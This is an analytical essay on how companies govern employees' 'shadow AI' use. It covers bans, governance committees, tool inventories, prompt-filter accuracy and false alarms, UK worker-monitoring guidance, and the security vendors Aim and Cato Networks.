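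A company can block AI quite thoroughly on the devices it manages. Kaspersky describes how to filter out the whole category of AI websites, ban browser extensions and use an allowlist, which lets only pre-approved programs run. Palo Alto Networks promotes a Gartner research note that also favours stricter control over what runs on company machines. AI built into other products is harder to block. A company has to block the whole social network X to block Grok inside it. SiliconANGLE reports that one vendor had catalogued about 3,000 applications with built-in AI.

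Many companies block a few tools and approve others. The software company SAS blocks a handful of AI services, notably the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and keeps a list of approved tools to which employees can request additions. Appfire, another software company, blocks a few high-risk sites and pays for a business version of ChatGPT. It would be hard for Getz to object to this approach, because the Aim product that Shoshani described let security teams block an app, redirect employees to an approved one or train them to use it safely.

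Samsung's later history fits this pattern, although the accounts of it are thin. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, writes that Samsung moved towards allowing AI again under tighter controls and with its own tools (Lee, in *Sunlight AI*, gives no date for this). Skila AI, a minor site whose account needs confirming, reports that the ban on public tools held until 2026, while staff had an in-house model called Gauss. Samsung then reportedly tried business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with about 2,500 employees and reversed the ban. If so, the ban may have failed, or it may have been a useful stopgap until safer contracts and better models were available. Toch would probably blame the in-house model, since he says such tools are "always worse" than the latest public ones.

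Total bans remain mainly where a leak would be unusually harmful. According to SiliconANGLE, some government agencies and companies in regulated industries still have them, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that they persisted among financial advisers and legal professionals. Governments also ban individual tools. Axios' *Shadow AI creates new headaches for company IT teams* reports that the Pentagon and the US Navy have banned DeepSeek, which processes queries on servers in China. Even Lee, who wants security teams to say yes by default, has a "red" category for information such as health records, customer finances and trade secrets, where employees must wait for a proper review.

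Getz would probably answer that regulated companies need controls more than bans. In the launch post, he wanted security staff in "the most conservative and heavily regulated" industries to lead AI adoption. The first FinSMEs interview includes praise from the CISO of Finance of America, a lender, for guardrails that suited the industry's rules. For a bank, preferring controls to bans is reasonable if the guardrails work. Getz also lists defence among the sectors Aim served, but he doesn't discuss classified material, where a single leaked document could do more damage than years of faster writing could offset.

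## What does Getz tell companies to do instead, and would it work?

Getz gave his fullest advice in May 2024, while he was running Aim, in a Dark Reading commentary called *3 Tips for Becoming the Champion of Your Organization's AI Committee*. He does use the phrase "shadow AI" there. He describes who should oversee a company's AI use, then tells CISOs to take an inventory, adopt AI in phases and allow its use with guardrails.

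### Who sits on the committee?

Getz would give seats on the committee to senior executives, lawyers or compliance officers, privacy and security specialists, and data scientists or AI engineers. He also suggests including outsiders, such as consultants, academics and customers. He gives the CISO a central role on the committee and responsibility for carrying out its recommendations.

His list doesn't mention the HR department or the staff who would use the tools. It may not be meant as complete, but the omission matters because a committee of executives and engineers can tell the sales manager that pasting in a contract is risky, yet may never learn why the manager did it.

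Committees can also leave nobody in charge. Bansal (2026), in *AI Governance Programs*, writes that 54% of organisations can't say who owns AI governance, and that the job often goes to a committee instead of a person. Bansal is chief operating officer of Schellman, which sells compliance audits, and gives no source for the figure. He offers a useful test, which is that a real governance programme should have an example of a decision it changed, a feature it killed or a time it made someone wait. A CISO who took Getz's advice to "Be the YES! guy" too literally would fail this test.

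### How does a company find its shadow AI?

Getz's inventory would cover public chatbots, outside LLMs, online business software and models the company built itself. He wants it to show how people use these tools, so that the CISO can focus on where they are used. He tells CISOs that this usage data is the most valuable information the committee has, and he equates it with return on investment. Equating the two goes too far. If 400 people open ChatGPT every day, they presumably find it useful, but the company still doesn't know what it has gained.

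He doesn't explain how to build the inventory. There are four common places to look.

| Where the company looks | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which AI sites people visit, and their prompts if the company decrypts the traffic | Devices on other networks, and models that run entirely on a laptop |
| Browser extensions | Text that people type or paste into websites | Desktop apps, and browsers without the extension |
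| Sign-in records | AI services that people open with a work login | Anyone who registers with a personal email address |
| Software on the device | Desktop apps, local models and AI agents | Devices the company doesn't manage |

The connection between a browser and ChatGPT is encrypted, so a company that wants to read prompts in transit installs its own certificate on employees' laptops. Its gateway can then decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Some services stop working when their traffic is decrypted, so the company has to exempt them. Cato Networks' *Product Updates* (2026) lists a new exemption for Fathom, an AI service that takes notes in meetings. The gateway could still detect that somebody had connected to Fathom, but not what they had discussed.

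Vendors point out gaps in each other's methods. In October 2026, Cato launched software that inspects prompts on the employee's own computer. *Cato Networks launches endpoint client* (Sencicle, 2026) reports Cato's claim that browser extensions have trouble identifying which AI tools employees use, and the analyst Chris DePuy's claim that desktop apps and local agents create blind spots for network controls. Both points are reasonable, although Cato's own detailed rules on access to AI apps relied on a browser plug-in that August. SC Media's *Shadow AI Epidemic*, a podcast episode with ties to a vendor, warns that ordinary device security misses software such as browser extensions.

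None of these methods would catch an employee who uses a chatbot on a personal phone over the mobile network. A company can narrow the gap by making people open work systems through a browser it controls, and Security MEA's *Cato Networks Cuts Browser Complexity with Universal ZTNA Upgrade* describes one that Cato sells for contractors and personal devices. It could also run an anonymous survey, which is cheap and would cover personal phones, though some people will lie. Either way, the inventory would show only the minimum number of AI tools in use. Aim Security's *Allow your employees to securely leverage AI* promises to find "every AI application adopted by your employees", which no product can do.

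### Starting without the company's data

Getz's second tip is to start with a business version of a chatbot that isn't connected to company data, or to try LLMs that don't learn from that data. The company then tests its security controls before going further.

This is probably his best advice, because it largely avoids the problems with training and file permissions, though it makes the chatbot less useful. Employees will paste documents into it by hand, so the text still reaches the provider, but under a contract the company has signed.

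Getz assumes "a successful phased rollout" but doesn't say when to move to the next phase. One sensible condition would be that a tester logged in as an ordinary employee can ask the assistant about salaries and redundancies without seeing anything that employee shouldn't.

### How accurate does a filter need to be?

Getz's third tip is to use guardrails that raise an alert when a prompt is risky or malicious, or breaks compliance standards. He mostly discusses harmful or illegal text that an LLM might produce, and hardly mentions confidential data. But this kind of guardrail can also look for confidential data, and Aim sold one that did.

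Suppose employees at a company send 10,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are sensitive. A filter catches 95% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sensitive prompts | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless prompts | 198 | 9,702 |

The filter raises 293 alerts, and only 95 of them, about a third, are correct. Harmless prompts are so much more common than sensitive ones that even a small error rate on them produces more false alerts than correct ones. If 600 prompts were sensitive, a share close to the 6% of conversations in LayerX's data, about three-quarters of the same filter's alerts would be correct. So a company needs to know roughly what share of its prompts are sensitive before it can interpret a vendor's accuracy figures.

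If the company blocks every flagged prompt, it interrupts 198 legitimate tasks a day and gives those employees a reason to use their phones instead. If analysts review the alerts at five minutes each, they need about 24 hours, or a working day for three people. A warning takes the employee only a few seconds. But when two warnings in three are wrong, people learn to click through them, and some of the 95 sensitive prompts will get through.

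I therefore expect the filter to work best if it blocks data it rarely misidentifies, such as card numbers and passwords, and warns users when detection depends on guessing what the text means.

 

Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGPT*, built a prototype along these lines. It blocks high-risk prompts, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones and replaces low-risk details with placeholders. They report a false alarm rate below 12% in their introduction, but in a test on made-up prompts about healthcare, finance and confidential company projects, the prototype flagged 78.6% of the harmless ones. The percentages imply a test of about 50 prompts, in which the prototype caught 15 of 22 sensitive ones and wrongly flagged 22 of 28 harmless ones. A plain keyword list caught all 22 sensitive prompts and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Desai and colleagues describe the over-blocking as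 a deliberate choice to protect intellectual property. At the invented company, a 78.6% false alarm rate would mean nearly 7,800 false alarms a day.

On prompts containing personal data, the prototype raised no false alarms but missed 18 of 60 leaks. Conventional pattern matching accounted for most of the detections.

A small test of a university prototype is weak evidence about Cato's filter. Better models can also greatly reduce false alarms. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested scanners that look for attacks in prompts, not leaks. About half of the harmless prompts set off an alarm when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the detector, compared with about 2% for GPT-4o, which also caught slightly fewer attacks. Both models are now old, so the 2% in the invented example may be achievable for leaks too, but a buyer should ask for evidence.

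### Should a company have rules it can't enforce?

Getz ends by telling CISOs not to approve policies "that you don't have a realistic way to enforce and measure". He says legal departments usually write the policy, while the CISO has to enforce it.

This test is a good defence against policies that exist only on paper, but it's too strict. A rule against putting customer data into a personal chatbot on a personal phone fails Getz's test, because the company can't see the phone. The rule is still worth having, because careful employees like those Kimbel and colleagues interviewed will probably follow a clear rule that no software checks. But the company shouldn't count on it to stop everyone else.

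### How many companies govern their AI use?

In Cato Networks' 2025 survey of IT leaders, 26% had a system for monitoring AI use. About half either didn't track it or dealt with it only reactively, and 13% called their management of shadow AI risks "highly effective". Cato benefits from low numbers here, and it describes one of the survey's results somewhat inconsistently. Its press release says 71% of respondents gave productivity as the main use case for AI adoption. *The Shadow AI reality* (Oaks, 2025), a post on Cato's blog, presents the 71% as being about why employees use *unapproved* tools.

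Official UK figures are similar. The government's science and technology department, DSIT, collected the data for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025. A summary for businesses, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026), reports that only 24% of businesses adopting AI had cyber security measures for its risks. Bansal puts the share of organisations with a fully mature AI governance programme at 27%. These three numbers are close mostly by coincidence, since a company could monitor AI use without a mature programme, but each suggests that Getz's advice is still far from standard practice.

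### Agents, suppliers and regulators

By November 2024, Getz had extended his advice beyond chatbots. In his Geneva write-up for Aim Security, he warned that AI agents do their intended tasks well but can become "highly unpredictable" if someone manipulates them. He also pointed out that tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio let ordinary employees build agents, so a company can no longer treat AI users and AI builders as separate groups.

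This has held up well. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* describes employees signing in to coding agents with personal accounts on company computers, where the agents can read files and run commands. Palo Alto Networks sells a product for this, but the mechanism is clear enough. An agent may open files the employee never thought about, whereas someone using a chatbot chooses what to paste.

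Getz also wanted companies to know which of their suppliers use AI and how, and to be able to monitor it. This is hard to reconcile with his own rule about enforceable policies, because a company can't watch what its payroll provider's staff paste into ChatGPT. It can ask questions and put terms in the contract, but that depends largely on transparency and trust, which Getz considers insufficient. Many companies don't do even that. Wired-Gov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* reports that only one in ten UK businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

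His most ambitious idea was that companies' internal AI rules could be a model for regulation. Rules that companies have tried out would give regulators something practical to start from. But companies write their rules mainly to protect themselves, and regulators also have to protect customers and employees. Regulators also haven't waited for companies to provide a model. By late May 2026, they and national bodies had jointly published guidance on AI agents and cyber security, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026).

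### What did Cato launch?

The product that Cato Networks launched in March 2026 covers employees' use of AI tools, as well as AI agents and AI applications that companies build themselves. Cato also put Nvidia chips in the more than 85 locations that its customers' traffic passes through. The chips run the models that inspect this traffic, so Cato doesn't have to send prompts to another cloud provider for analysis. Getz said the two products would let companies govern AI "without sacrificing performance or adding operational complexity".

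Cato has kept adding to it. By August, a company could warn employees who opened a risky AI app, make them acknowledge the warning or redirect them to an approved app. In November, Cato Networks (2026) announced AgentSense, which it says stops harmful actions by AI agents before they happen.

### Does it matter that Getz sells the remedy?

Getz's commentary recommends an inventory of AI use and mentions "AI-focused security solutions" that can enforce guardrails. His company, Aim, sold both, and its marketing invited CISOs to "Become the MVP of the AI Steering committee".

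In his defence, companies can follow much of Getz's advice without buying anything from Aim. They can form a committee, buy a business chatbot and keep their files disconnected from it. Bansal, who sells audits instead of filters, also tells companies to start with visibility.

The commercial interest matters more in judging whether the software works. Aim's marketing page cites 10 million AI interactions and 300,000 users, which measure usage, but gives no error rates. The customers Cato quotes praise convenience or potential. For instance, the chief information officer of PlayPower said Cato's new software *could* help organisations protect data consistently. There seem to be no public independent tests of how many leaks Aim's or Cato's filters catch, and no before-and-after figures from a customer, so a CISO has to run a trial to find out.

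### Is reading prompts surveillance?

Yes, at least as the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines monitoring workers. The law allows such monitoring, but according to the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, employers must have a lawful basis for it, tell workers about the monitoring in all but exceptional cases and choose the least intrusive means. Consent is usually not a valid basis, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. The ICO also wants employers to seek workers' views while planning the monitoring, which is another reason to include workers on Getz's committee.

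The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* says it would be difficult to justify reading emails and messages if traffic data would serve the purpose. The guidance is under review after a change in the law and doesn't discuss chatbot prompts, but the same reasoning seems to apply to them. A company that only wants to know which AI tools people use doesn't need to read what they type, which sometimes includes questions about their health, their debts or their managers.

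The guidance also weakens Getz's case against bans. The ICO suggests blocking suspicious traffic, and letting the worker ask for a review, as an alternative to more detailed monitoring. A block can therefore be better for privacy than allowing the tools and monitoring their use, as Getz recommends.

His advice to share usage data with the rest of the business also risks what the ICO calls "function creep". A company might collect prompts to prevent leaks and later use them to judge who works hard. Reports that don't identify individuals would avoid most of this risk, but Cato's October software is designed to link each prompt and response to a user.

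The best reply on Getz's behalf is that prompts often contain other people's data. A customer whose complaint ends up in a personal chatbot account has a privacy interest too, and an automatic filter can protect it without a human reading most prompts. How well this works depends partly on the number of false alarms. At the invented company, an analyst who reviewed every alert would read 198 harmless prompts a day. It also depends on how prompts are stored, because a monitoring system that keeps them creates a new collection of the company's most sensitive text. Cato lets customers keep that collection in Cato's storage or their own.

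Employees are unlikely to welcome any of this. In research for ICO (2023), 70% of the public said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. The figure was 83% for monitoring of personal devices, according to Personnel Today. This makes phones, the largest gap in discovery, also the hardest gap to close without intruding on employees.

### A product or a feature?

In Aim's launch post, Getz wrote that securing generative AI takes "more than a new feature in a generic security tool" and called for a dedicated platform. But Aim's technology is now part of a general security platform, and a customer in Cato's launch announcement praised it because it "isn't another console or separate enforcement layer".

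Getz could fairly reply that he was criticising shallow add-ons. Cato bought a specialist's whole product, put Getz in charge of AI security and still sells the product separately to companies that don't want Cato's other products. Combining it with a network platform may also improve discovery of shadow AI, since no single method detects all of it.

But the market has moved away from the idea that companies need a separate vendor. *Five top platforms for governing shadow AI in the enterprise*, a promotional article by Miranda (2026), lists Microsoft, Check Point, Netskope and Palo Alto Networks alongside the specialist LayerX. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care says that discovery tools and prompt filters each solve only part of the problem. He expects the lasting products to be those that decide, as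 an agent works, what it may do and for whom. A CISO who already pays for one of the big platforms could run a thousand of the company's own prompts through that platform's filter and through Cato's, and count the mistakes each makes.
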